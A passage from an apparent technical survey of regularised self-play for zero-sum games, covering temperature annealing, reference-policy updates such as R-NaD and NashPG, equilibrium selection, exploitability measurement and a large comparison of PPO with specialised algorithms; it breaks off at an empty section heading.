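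Researchers usually lower the temperature α a little in every round, so the solution keeps moving as the learner approaches it. For a rough calculation of how fast α can fall, suppose it falls as t^(−c) and the step size η is proportional to α. The solution then moves by about t^(−c−1) per round, while the learner closes a fraction of about t^(−2c) of the remaining distance. The distance between them is therefore about the ratio of the two, t^(c−1), which shrinks faster than α only if c is below 1/2. Sokota and colleagues lowered both α and η as 1/√t, exactly at this limit, where success may depend on the constant factors. They chose these factors separately for each game, for example setting α to 1/√t in Kuhn poker and 5/√t in Leduc poker.

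*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves convergence for a slower schedule, using multiplicative weights with an entropy bonus whose temperature falls as t^(−1/6). The result covers a class of games that includes ordinary two-player ones. With exact payoffs, the last iterate comes within ε of equilibrium after about 1/ε⁶ rounds, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many rounds. The algorithm also keeps every probability above a small, shrinking floor. Apart from that floor, it is almost the same as annealed magnetic mirror descent, whose update is equivalent to an ordinary mirror descent step on the regularised game with step size η/(1 + ηα), as Sokota and colleagues prove.

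*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) obtains a better rate for a different update. Both players see the current state of a multi-step game and adjust their policies by gradient steps. If the penalty and step size both shrink on a suitable schedule, the error after k updates is of order k^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as many updates.

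Games with a continuous range of actions are much harder. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics for Continuous Multi-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that an annealed process converges, but its error bound falls only as log log t / log t, which is 0.19 at t = one million and still 0.12 at t = one trillion.

None of these results covers a learner that uses sampled payoffs and updates each information state of a hidden-information game separately while the temperature falls, which is the combination practitioners would most like to use. Sokota and colleagues list annealing among the open problems of their method. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) still cites a guarantee for the method only for the quantal response equilibrium, which leaves exploitability above zero. Another way to remove the remaining error is to keep the temperature fixed and move the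 reference policy.

### Comparison with counterfactual regret minimisation

Sokota and colleagues tested annealed magnetic mirror descent against CFR in the same four small games, using exact payoffs for both. The largest was Leduc poker, with 9,300 non-terminal histories. The last iterate of magnetic mirror descent did about as well as CFR, and sometimes better, while CFR+ beat both. They conclude that CFR+ remains the best choice for games small enough to solve with tabular methods.

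Magnetic mirror descent took fewer than 1,000 iterations to bring exploitability in Leduc poker down to about 0.08. An earlier regularised method, a version of follow the regularised leader with an added penalty, had taken 200,000. On the Diplomacy payoff tables, CFR tended to lead at first, but magnetic mirror descent tended to catch up over longer runs.

The tuning somewhat favours magnetic mirror descent, because its schedules used different constants for each game, while CFR has no step size or temperature. With sampled payoffs, the corresponding version of CFR generally did better when both methods used the simplest payoff estimates. The authors point out that this comparison favoured CFR, because their CFR player learned from actions chosen by a more exploratory policy, which keeps the estimates bounded, while magnetic mirror descent learned only from its own play.

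### Noisy and sampled payoffs

The theorem for magnetic mirror descent assumes full feedback. Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, study players who see a payoff for every action, but with random noise added. Their method is multiplicative weights with an extra term in each action's payoff:

(μ/π(a)) × (r(a) − π(a))

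Here r is the reference policy and μ serves as the temperature. The term raises the payoff of any action that the player uses less than the reference does, and it becomes very large as the action's probability approaches zero. It also comes from a KL penalty, but one that measures the divergence of the reference from the policy instead of the reverse.

When the policies stop changing, no action earns more than μ above the policy's average payoff, so exploitability is at most μ regardless of the number of actions. With exact payoffs, the policies approach this fixed point exponentially fast. With noisy payoffs, they still converge to it with probability one under mild conditions on the noise, whereas optimistic multiplicative weights can end up cycling.

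Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action it chose. It can still form an unbiased estimate (one that is correct on average) of every action's payoff by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of choosing that action, and recording zero for the other actions. If the row player in the example picks its first action with probability 0.4 and wins 2, it records 5 for the first action and 0 for the second. The estimate can be very large when the probability is small, since the same win at a probability of 0.01 would be recorded as 200.

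Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, show that a regularised learner can cope with this. With a fixed temperature and a step size that shrinks as 1/t, the expected KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium after t rounds is at most

2(n + m) / (α² t)

for payoffs between 0 and 1. Shrinking this bound a thousandfold takes a thousand times as many rounds, whereas with exact payoffs the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the reduction. The bound puts the policies within a distance of order 1/(α√T) of the regularised equilibrium after T rounds, and the equilibrium itself has exploitability of order α. The two errors balance when α is about T^(−1/4), which makes the total error T^(−1/4) as well. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Earlier methods had guaranteed only T^(−1/8) with high probability, or T^(−1/6) on average.

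Fiegel and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on T^(−1/4) in root-mean-square error, or T^(−1/3) in average error, if the players learn independently, don't see each other's actions, and must keep converging while they play. The average policy can reach T^(−1/2) under the same conditions.

The difficulty arises because the closer one player gets to equilibrium, the less the other can learn from playing against it. In the running example, when the column player is at q = 0.4, both of the row player's actions earn 0.2, so the row player can't tell from its payoffs which action to use more. At q = 0.41 their payoffs differ by only 0.05, and the row player needs many games to detect this. An algorithm that only has to output a good average can keep playing uneven policies and learn from them.

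This limit applies to separate learners who observe only their own results. It matters less for self-play, because a single program controls both sides and can record both players' actions. Fiegel and colleagues note that players who see each other's actions can estimate the payoff table directly and recover the T^(−1/2) rate, provided they keep trying every action. In a large game, however, no program can store the whole payoff table, so self-play there is probably somewhere between the two cases.

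Their regularised method also requires the length of training to be fixed in advance in order to set the temperature α, and its guarantee is weaker for rounds long before the end. Letting α fall as t^(−1/4) would be an obvious remedy, but they could not prove that this converges, because the regularised solution can approach the true equilibrium too slowly when one player's equilibrium policy leaves some action unused. Instead, they restart the method with longer and longer horizons, which requires the two players to share a random seed so that both switch between the old run and the new one in the same rounds.

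*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) addresses both shortcomings. It replaces entropy with the log-barrier, −Σ ln π(a), which grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. This keeps the learner away from policies where its payoff estimates are least reliable. When the reference policy is uniform, the mutation term of Abe and colleagues is the gradient of the log-barrier, up to a constant.

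## Updating the reference policy to reach an exact equilibrium

A fixed reference leaves a bias because it pulls the players toward itself even at the Nash equilibrium. In the running example with an even reference and α = 1, two players at the equilibrium p = q = 0.4 would drift toward the regularised solution. The pull vanishes only if the reference is an equilibrium. Nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, but the regularised solution is closer to it than the reference was. A learner can therefore use that solution as its next reference, solve again and repeat, without lowering the temperature.

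The table shows this for the example at α = 1. D is the KL divergence of the Nash equilibrium from the current policies, summed over both players.

| Solves | p | q | D | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even mix) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0403 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.0160 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.0066 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.0027 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.0005 | 0.030 |
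| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | below 0.0001 | 0.002 |

Ten solves at α = 1 bring exploitability close to 0.0016, the level that a single solve with a fixed even reference reaches at α = 0.01. The bound for magnetic mirror descent gives about 310 rounds for the ten solves, compared with about 276,000 for the single solve.

### The proximal-point argument

Let (ρ, σ) be the current references, (x, y) the regularised equilibrium they lead to, and (x*, y*) any Nash equilibrium of the original game. The softmax rule says that ln(x(a)/ρ(a)) = u(a)/α − c, where u(a) is what action a earns against y and c is the same for every action. Averaging this equation first over x* and then over x gives

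KL(x*, ρ) − KL(x*, x) = J(x*, y)/α − c

KL(x, ρ) = J(x, y)/α − c

Subtracting the second line from the first removes c. The column player's policies satisfy a matching equation, and when we add the two, J(x, y) cancels as well. Writing z*, z and r for the three pairs of policies, with KL summed over the players, we get

KL(z*, r) = KL(z*, z) + KL(z, r) + [J(x*, y) − J(x, y*)]/α

The last term is never negative, because x* earns at least the value of the game against any y, and y* holds any x to at most that value. So moving from the old reference to the new solution reduces the distance to the Nash equilibrium by at least KL(z, r), the distance the policies moved. In the example, the last term is zero because both equilibrium policies earn exactly 0.2 against any opponent. The first solve therefore lowers D by exactly KL(z, r), which is about 0.024.

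Optimisation theorists call this scheme a proximal-point method. *Nash Policy Gradient* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves the inequality for a general class of penalties and derives convergence from it. The distances between successive policies sum to no more than the starting divergence, so they shrink to zero. The policies stay in a bounded set, so a subsequence approaches a limit, and solving again with that limit as the reference returns the same policies. When the solution equals its reference, the penalty's gradient is zero, so neither player can gain by changing policy and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Applying the inequality to this equilibrium shows that the distance to it never rises, so the whole sequence converges to it.

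The argument does not require a unique equilibrium, and the divergence from every equilibrium falls at the same time. According to Yu and colleagues, earlier convergence proofs required either a unique equilibrium or equilibria that give every action positive probability.

Their own proof has a weakness, however, because it defines the solving step only for policies that give every action positive probability, while many games have equilibria that leave some actions unused. At such boundary points, solving again may leave the policies unchanged even though they are not an equilibrium. In the example, if both reference policies always play the first action, the KL penalty rules out every other action, so the players stay there even though the column player would gain by switching.

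We can largely repair this with the same equation, which holds for any pair of policies in place of z* until the final step. Adding it up over K solves, starting from even references, shows that the average of the K solutions satisfies

exploitability ≤ α (ln n + ln m) / (2K)

This is the bound for a fixed reference divided by the number of solves. If the solutions converge, their average converges to the same point, so that point is a Nash equilibrium even if it leaves some actions unused. The starting reference, however, must include every action.

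### Regularised Nash Dynamics

*From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) extended the cycling results for follow-the-regularised-leader to sequential games with hidden information. It then showed that adding a regularisation term to the rewards makes the dynamics converge, and that algorithms can build on this to reach the Nash equilibrium exactly. This work led to Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm used to train DeepNash, an agent for the board game Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes R-NaD in three steps.

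The first step transforms the rewards. When the row player uses action a and the column player uses action b, the row player receives its ordinary reward plus

−α ln(x(a)/ρ(a)) + α ln(y(b)/σ(b))

A player thus loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains reward when the opponent does the same. Averaging the two terms over both players' actions gives the KL penalties of the regularised game.

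The second step runs replicator dynamics on the transformed rewards. On the original rewards these dynamics circle the equilibrium, with D constant. On the transformed rewards, let D̂ be the divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the current policies, and D̂ᵣ the same divergence with its two arguments swapped. The terms that come from the game cancel as before, and the penalty leaves

dD̂/dt = −α (D̂ + D̂ᵣ)

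D̂ therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). This makes it a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path until the system comes to rest, so the system cannot cycle. Minimising exploitability would be more direct, but computing it during training requires finding a best response at every step, which is infeasible in a game as large as Stratego.

The third step makes the solution the new reference, and the loop starts again.

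The DeepNash paper illustrates the loop on matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails and one wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The equilibrium is an even mix. Both references start at 99.9% heads, with a temperature of 0.2 (which the paper writes as η). If p and q are the two players' probabilities of heads, the softmax rule gives the first solution as

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 6.91 + 10 (2q − 1)

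ln(q/(1 − q)) = 6.91 − 10 (2p − 1)

where 6.91 is the log-odds of the starting reference. The solution is p = 0.897 and q = 0.263, which agrees with the 0.896 and 0.263 that Perolat and colleagues print. They plot three iterations but give numbers only for the first. Applying the same rule twice more fills in the rest.

| Policies | Matching player, heads | Other player, heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
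| First reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| First solution | 0.897 | 0.263 | 0.634 |
| Second solution | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.142 |
| Third solution | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.024 |

The first solution is still poor because the starting reference gives tails almost no probability. The next two solutions start from much better references and close most of the remaining gap.

With a neural network, the dynamics step cannot run to completion. DeepNash trains for a fixed number of steps, treats the result as an approximate solution, and blends gradually from the old transformed rewards to the new ones so that the learning target does not change abruptly. Abe and colleagues' mutation method similarly copies the current policy into the reference every N rounds. Neither method solves each regularised game exactly, so the proximal-point theorem applies to both only approximately.

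### A large, fixed temperature

Yu and colleagues developed Nash Policy Gradient (NashPG) for learners that estimate gradients from sampled games. Lowering the temperature is risky for these learners because the pull toward the reference shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the policies may start cycling again. NashPG keeps the temperature high and improves accuracy by updating the reference.

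A higher temperature is not always better, because at a high temperature each solve is quick but the policies barely move from the reference. Near the equilibrium of the running example, each exact solve divides D by about 1 + 1.44/α². The table combines this factor with the theorem for magnetic mirror descent to estimate the work needed to reduce D a thousandfold.

| Temperature α | Solves needed | Rounds per solve | Total rounds |
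|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 484 | 3 | about 1,450 |
| 1 | 8 | 31 | about 250 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2,767 | about 5,500 |

The rounds per solve are worst-case guarantees, so the totals are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an intermediate temperature works best. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, a temperature of 0.2 did slightly better than 0.4 and clearly better than 0.1. After 50,000 training steps, exploitability in Kuhn poker averaged 0.0138, 0.0046 and 0.0059 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and in Leduc poker it averaged 0.0075, 0.0028 and 0.0029. Each average comes from four runs, and the spread between runs was often about as large as the average, so the results are little evidence that 0.2 is better than 0.4. The same temperature also gives a different strength of regularisation in each game, because the Leduc rewards were divided by 20.

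The algorithm itself is a small change to ordinary policy gradient training. Both players take a set number of gradient steps on

expected payoff − α × average KL(π, ρ) over the situations visited

and then copy their current policies into the references. In the experiments this happened 50 times, with 1,000 or 2,000 gradient steps in between. The method stores only the current and reference policies, and works with any standard policy gradient estimator.

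Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this algorithm differs from the one their theorem covers. The theorem concerns probabilities over complete plans for the game, and there are far too many plans to list. NashPG instead penalises the policy in each information state and weights the states by how often play reaches them, which also depends on the opponent. Nobody has proved that this version converges. The training settings they list for all methods also include an entropy bonus of 0.05. If NashPG kept that bonus, the bonus acted as a second, fixed reference policy, and even exact solves would have left some bias.

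Their phrase "strictly monotonic improvement" refers to KL divergence from equilibrium, and exploitability can rise along the way. If the references in the running example are p = 0.5 and q = 0.4 and the temperature is 10, one exact solve lowers D from 0.0201 to 0.0198 but raises exploitability from 0.100 to 0.110. Someone who stops training early therefore can't be sure that the latest policy is harder to beat than the one before it.

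### Stale references

NashPG and R-NaD keep the reference fixed for a number of updates, then replace it with a snapshot of the current policy. A running average follows the policy continuously instead. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, compares the two approaches and argues that the running average is the safer default.

In small matrix games, GARIP takes an optimistic multiplicative-weights step and then mixes the result with a small share of the average of all its past policies. Once play settles, the policy equals its average, so the mixing no longer biases it. Savcı proves that the last iterate converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every action, and conjectures that it converges from any starting point when the share is small. With a large share, the policy and its average can converge to each other too early, and in larger games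 this left exploitability stuck at roughly 0.1, measured as the sum of the two players' gains.

The neural version uses an exponential moving average, which replaces a fraction τ of the reference with the current policy after each update. Both kinds of reference can lag too far behind the policy. If the policy moves a distance d per update and the reference is ℓ updates behind, the pull toward the old policy is roughly proportional to αℓd. Once this pull outweighs the incentive to increase reward, the policy moves back toward an earlier version of itself that an opponent can exploit.

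When the reference policy is a snapshot replaced every K updates, its lag climbs from 0 to K − 1 and then returns to 0, so the peak lag is twice the mean. A moving average keeps its lag at about 1/τ. A constant lag has the lowest possible peak for a given mean, because the peak cannot be lower than the mean. If the peak lag is what causes the damage, the moving average is therefore the safest choice among weighted averages of past policies.

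Savcı tested that condition in the Coin Game, a small grid game, by freezing each trained policy and training a new opponent against it. A run counted as collapsed if the new opponent made a profit. Each percentage in the table covers 40 runs, ten at each of four regularisation strengths.

| Peak lag, in updates | Snapshot runs that collapsed | Moving-average runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| about 100 | 0% (K = 100) | 0% (τ = 0.01) |
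| about 200 | 25% (K = 200) | 25% (τ = 0.005) |
| about 400 | 47% (K = 400) | 50% (τ = 0.0025) |
| about 800 | 55% (K = 800) | 75% (τ = 0.00125) |

At equal peak lag, moving-average and snapshot references lead to collapse about equally often, except at the slowest setting, where the moving average does worse. The paper's headline comparison found 0 collapses in 40 runs with a moving average at τ = 0.01 and 10 in 40 with snapshots at K = 200. These settings have the same mean lag, but the snapshot's peak lag is twice as high, and reducing K to 100 eliminates its collapses too. Across all the settings tried, the collapse rates were 25.4% for the moving average and 31.9% for snapshots, a difference within the statistical error. The evidence for preferring τ = 0.01 to K = 200, both common settings, is therefore stronger than the evidence for preferring moving averages to snapshots in general.

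The proximal-point theorem does not predict this problem, because it allows any number of solves, and in theory holding a reference for longer only completes the current one. With a fixed training budget, however, a long reset period means few new references, and at a high temperature the final policy may still be close to an early reference. The collapse rates are also consistent with this explanation.

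Once tuned, the two references perform about equally well. At a standard setting in the Coin Game, new opponents scored an average of −11.3 against GARIP, −11.1 against R-NaD, −1.7 against plain self-play and +7.8 against an agent with a fixed reference. In Connect Four, they won 43% of games against GARIP, 44% against R-NaD and 79% against plain self-play. GARIP did better in Othello, where opponents won 55% of games against it and 67% against R-NaD.

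In Animal Shogi, a simplified Japanese chess, plain self-play by contrast improved steadily instead of cycling. New opponents won only 25% of games against the resulting agent, and it beat both regularised agents head to head. Regularisation can therefore make an agent weaker in a game where plain self-play already converges.

Savcı tested R-NaD with abrupt resets at a fixed interval. DeepNash uses gradual transitions, so the collapses don't show that it would have the same problem.

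### Averaging network weights

*EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) also uses a moving average as the reference, but compares it with an even reference whose pull weakens during training. It averages the weights of the policy network, which is not the same as averaging the policies themselves. That difference was the objection to using weight averages as the final output of self-play, but it matters less for a reference, which only has to stay near recent policies and change slowly. In practice, the averaged network was often less exploitable than the latest one.

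Their main argument is that an even reference pulls the policy toward every action, including ones that no sensible player would use. Suppose the row player in the running example can also forfeit, at a cost of 2. With an even reference and α = 1, it would forfeit about 5% of the time however long it trained. If each solution becomes the reference for the next solve, the rate drops to about 0.6% after the second solve and keeps falling.

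Maidment and colleagues tested this by adding a forfeit option to three small games. They then built harder versions in which a player must walk across a grid to select each action and forfeits if it fails to arrive in time, so most sequences of moves end in a forfeit. In the grid version of a biased rock-paper-scissors, EMAgnet converged within 2 million steps. With a linearly weakening pull toward the even reference, the agent learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps, and with a different schedule it stayed highly exploitable throughout. The pull kept the agent forfeiting while it was strong, and once it was weak enough for the agent to reach the useful actions, it was too weak to keep the agent mixing between them.

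The methods performed much more similarly in the original games without forfeits, where EMAgnet did better in two and about the same in the third. Each result averages 24 runs, and all methods used the same tuning procedure. The paper does not compare EMAgnet with snapshot references, so its results support moving the reference but don't show which way of moving it is best. It also does not prove convergence, and in the grid game the final policy kept cycling slightly near the equilibrium.

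### Choosing among several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, the reference policy also affects which one the learner reaches. Suppose the row player in the running example has a third, safe action that pays 0.2 whatever the column player does. Every policy that plays the first two actions in the ratio 2 to 3 and puts the remaining probability on the safe action is then an equilibrium policy and guarantees 0.2.

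A mix of 40% first action and 60% second action earns exactly 0.2 against every opponent, the same as the safe action. Softmax updates therefore leave one combination of the row player's probabilities unchanged:

0.4 ln x₁ + 0.6 ln x₂ − ln x₃

If the policy starts at its reference, neither solving the regularised game nor resetting the reference changes this number, and it determines a single equilibrium policy. Starting from equal probabilities leads to 0.265, 0.397 and 0.338, the equilibrium policy with the most entropy. Starting from 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 leads to an equilibrium policy that plays the safe action 80% of the time. In both cases the result is the equilibrium policy x with the smallest KL(x, ρ), where ρ is the first reference.

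Leal (2026) conjectures in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* that this rule holds for R-NaD in all two-player zero-sum games. In 162 random games where both methods converged, R-NaD always reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium, while CFR+ reached one with lower entropy in 94% of them. All of these games consist of a two-by-two core plus one to three safe actions. In such games the conserved combination already determines which equilibrium R-NaD reaches whenever it converges, so these results are weak evidence about other kinds of game.

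Kuhn poker is a better test because it has hidden information and several moves. Its equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs with the lowest card, and the one with maximum entropy bluffs 20.1% of the time. R-NaD settled at 18.0% and CFR+ at 6.8%. R-NaD's equilibrium had 99.7% of the maximum entropy. Changing the initial reference moved R-NaD's bluffing rate between 8% and 18%, but with strongly biased references the rate did not follow the rule. The conjecture therefore looks like a good approximation in Kuhn poker, but it remains unproven for sequential games.

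*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) uses this effect to choose an equilibrium. In five small games, Leal started the reference at the chosen equilibrium and then updated it as usual. The resulting policies were within 0.007 of the requested probability on average, with exploitability below 0.0001. To separate the effect of the reference from that of the starting policy, Leal started some Kuhn poker agents at a bluffing rate of 5% with a reference at 30%, and others at 30% with a reference at 5%. Both groups ended at their reference's rate. Frequent updates did not erase the choice, although a reference that started at 3% drifted to about 7% when it was updated every ten iterations.

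Steering worked less well near the edge of one game's set of equilibria, where a requested probability of 0.32 produced 0.186. That game also has a safe action, so exact updates should have preserved the requested equilibrium. This suggests that the error came from the solver's approximations. With the default step size, some other games did not converge, and in one the agents reached near-equilibrium policies scattered along the whole set of equilibria. A single run of that game could therefore look successful even though its position in the set was mostly accidental. All of these games have at most twelve information states and use exact payoffs, so it is unclear whether steering works equally well in large games.

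The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the worst case, since every equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game. Leal confirmed this in Kuhn poker, where the worst-case payoff was the same at all nine bluffing rates tested, up to a small numerical error. The choice does affect earnings against opponents who make mistakes. In the first paper, Leal tested the Kuhn policies against 25 opponents who folded or called too often, and the maximum-entropy policy did at least as well as the CFR+ policy against all of them. In two of the matrix games, the CFR+ policy did better against 17 of the 25 opponents. All the differences were below 0.02 per game.

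## Measuring exploitability in deep reinforcement learning

The convergence theorems do not cover neural networks, so researchers have to measure how exploitable a particular trained agent is by finding an exact or approximate best response to its policy.

### Computing an exact best response

To compute an attacker's best response, a program holds the agent's policy fixed and walks through the whole game tree. It multiplies the payoff at each possible ending by the probability of the agent's and chance's moves on the way there, leaving out the attacker's. It then works backward from the endings. Where the agent or chance moves, it adds up the values of the branches. Where the attacker moves, it groups the histories that look the same to the attacker, adds up the value of each action across the group, and keeps the action with the highest total. The value at the start of the game is the attacker's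 best payoff from one seat, and averaging this over both seats gives the exploitability.

The grouping changes the computed best response. Suppose the row player in the running example mixes evenly and lays its choice face down before the column player moves. The column player's best response is its second action, which holds the row player to 0 on average. A program that chose separately in each history would answer each row action with the opposite one and hold the row player to −1, which no real opponent could do without seeing the row player's choice.

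This calculation visits every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. It also needs the agent's action probabilities in every information state, which can mean evaluating a neural network millions of times. Rudolph and colleagues timed the standard routine in the OpenSpiel library on Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice. The routine took 527 seconds with two four-sided dice per player, but ran out of memory on a 256 GB machine when the dice had five sides.

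Their own program took 11 seconds for the larger game. It represents each policy by the products of a player's own action probabilities, as magnetic mirror descent does when extended to sequential games. If x and y are the two players' vectors of products and A is the matching payoff matrix, the expected payoff is x·Ay. The program computes Ay once, generating the entries of A as needed, and then finds the best x by working backward through one player's information states. This representation is about a thousand times more compact than the game tree, but in a game with many options per turn, a few extra moves cancel that saving.

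Researchers can also measure exploitability exactly by designing the game to allow it. In the grid games of Maidment and colleagues, players choose actions in a small underlying game by walking to them. Neither player sees the other walking, so each walking policy is equivalent to a probability for each action, plus a probability of forfeiting. The agent has to learn long sequences of moves, but the researchers can compute its exploitability in the small game.

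### Approximate attacks and the lower-bound problem

For larger games, researchers look for a good attack instead of the best one. Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling devised local best response for poker. The attacker has access to the agent's policy and uses each of the agent's actions to update the probabilities of the hands the agent may hold. It then compares its options, assuming for simplicity that there will be no more bets after this decision.

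Suppose the pot holds 10 chips and the attacker considers betting 10 more. The agent would fold 60% of the time, and the attacker would win 20% of the hands in which the agent calls. The bet is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4

If checking would win the pot 30% of the time, it is worth only 3, so the attacker bets. The method takes little compute because it never searches the rest of the betting, but this also means the attacker cannot plan a bluff over several rounds. Lisý and Bowling still used it to show that leading poker programs of the time were far from equilibrium.

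A learned best response needs less knowledge of the game. The researcher freezes the agent and trains an attacker against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the frozen agent does not change, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment, which avoids the cycling of self-play. Finbarr Timbers and colleagues strengthened such attackers by combining learning with tree search. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark built on a fighting game, trains its attackers with a standard policy gradient method and notes that this has become a common substitute for computing exact exploitability.

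Both methods give a lower bound on exploitability, up to sampling error, because the best response earns at least as much as any legal opponent, including the attacker. A successful attack therefore proves that the agent is exploitable. *Reinforcement Learning* reports that trained attackers eventually won more than half their games against every agent tested, and concludes that none of the agents was at an equilibrium or even close to one. If the game favours neither side, any win rate above one half supports the claim that an agent was not at an equilibrium, but showing that it was not even close requires a rate well above one half.

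A failed attack is only weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. An agent could play perfectly except that it resigns after one particular sequence of ten opposing moves, with four options at each move. Its exploitability would be maximal, because an opponent who knew the sequence would win every game. But there are about a million such sequences, so an attacker that explored at random for 100,000 games would have only about a 9% chance of finding the right one. Real weaknesses are rarely this well hidden, although the strongest Go programs had some that ordinary opponents had not exposed.

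Matches between trained agents also provide lower bounds on exploitability. If one agent wins 0.3 per game from another, averaged over the two seats, the loser's exploitability is at least 0.3. The result gives no such bound for the winner, which may still be exploitable by an opponent it has not played.

### The policy gradient hypothesis

For years, most researchers assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods were unsuited to games with hidden information, because plain self-play cycles instead of converging. They therefore built deep learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Rudolph and colleagues questioned this assumption after magnetic mirror descent had done well, since its update closely resembles those of methods already in wide use.

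The most popular of these is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It estimates the advantage A of each action taken, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average. Let r be the action's new probability divided by its old one. PPO then maximises the average of

min( r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where clip keeps r between the two limits. With ε = 0.1, the objective gives no further reward for raising a good action's probability from 0.40 past 0.44 in one round of updates. PPO implementations usually also offer an entropy bonus, originally meant to encourage exploration.

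PPO has all three parts of magnetic mirror descent's objective. It maximises expected payoff, its entropy bonus pulls the policy toward a uniform reference policy, and its clipping limits the size of each update. On this view, plain PPO with a sufficiently large entropy bonus is already a regularised equilibrium method. Rudolph and colleagues therefore hypothesised that such policy gradient methods, when well tuned, would match or beat the specialised alternatives.

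They suggest several reasons why earlier studies had found otherwise. Researchers who expect a baseline to fail have little incentive to tune it, and tuning is hard when agents can be compared only through matches, because A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A. The strength of the entropy bonus seems especially important. Averaged over their games, coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Many earlier PPO baselines may therefore have had almost no regularisation.

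### Seven thousand training runs

Testing the hypothesis required large games whose exploitability could still be computed exactly. Earlier studies mostly reported exact exploitability in games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. An agent can visit each of these many times and learn precise action probabilities, whereas in a large game it must play well in situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues chose five games with between 6 and 27 million information states: Liar's Dice, and classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three Hex in which players cannot see each other's pieces. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again under the classical rules and loses the turn under the abrupt rules.

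They compared seven algorithms:

- PPO, magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO with separate phases for training its value estimates;
- neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which learns best responses and trains a second network to imitate their average;
- PSRO, the deep learning version of double oracle;
- ESCHER, a deep learning version of CFR;
- R-NaD, the method behind DeepNash.

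In the tuning launch, each algorithm played each game with 50 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. Choosing the best of 50 settings on three seeds favours settings that were lucky. The evaluation launch therefore reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds each, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and the whole experiment used more than 345,000 CPU hours.

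None of the specialised methods outperformed the three policy gradient methods, which performed about equally well. NFSP and R-NaD came close in some games but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. It has to explore with uniformly random play, which Rudolph and colleagues say makes it hard to reach the positions that matter.

Rudolph and colleagues plot most final exploitabilities instead of listing them, but they print the results of matches between selected policies. The last three columns of the table give MMD's average payoff per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. Each side played half the games in each seat.

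| Game | Information states | Value to first player | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

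Each payoff is also a lower bound on the loser's exploitability, and PSRO's actual exploitability was far higher than these bounds. Its median over the 50 settings was between 0.99 and 1 in the four board games, where 1 means that some opponent wins every game from either seat. Even the 10th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.80. Training each best response for twenty times as many episodes made the results worse, probably because fewer best responses then fit into the 10 million steps.

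Dark Hex was a partial exception, since PSRO found an exact equilibrium there in some runs. The first player can force a win without randomising, so a method that collects pure strategies needs to find only one that always wins. The second player always loses to best play, so exploitability in Dark Hex depends entirely on the first player's policy.

Matches among the three policy gradient methods were close, with no average payoff above 0.03, but this does not mean that the methods were near equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code against earlier published results, approximate exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. The best tabular solvers got below 0.001 in both games within 512 iterations. The comparison does not equalise computation, because a tabular iteration covers the entire game, but it shows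 how much exploitability remained in agents that looked evenly matched.

### How far the result goes

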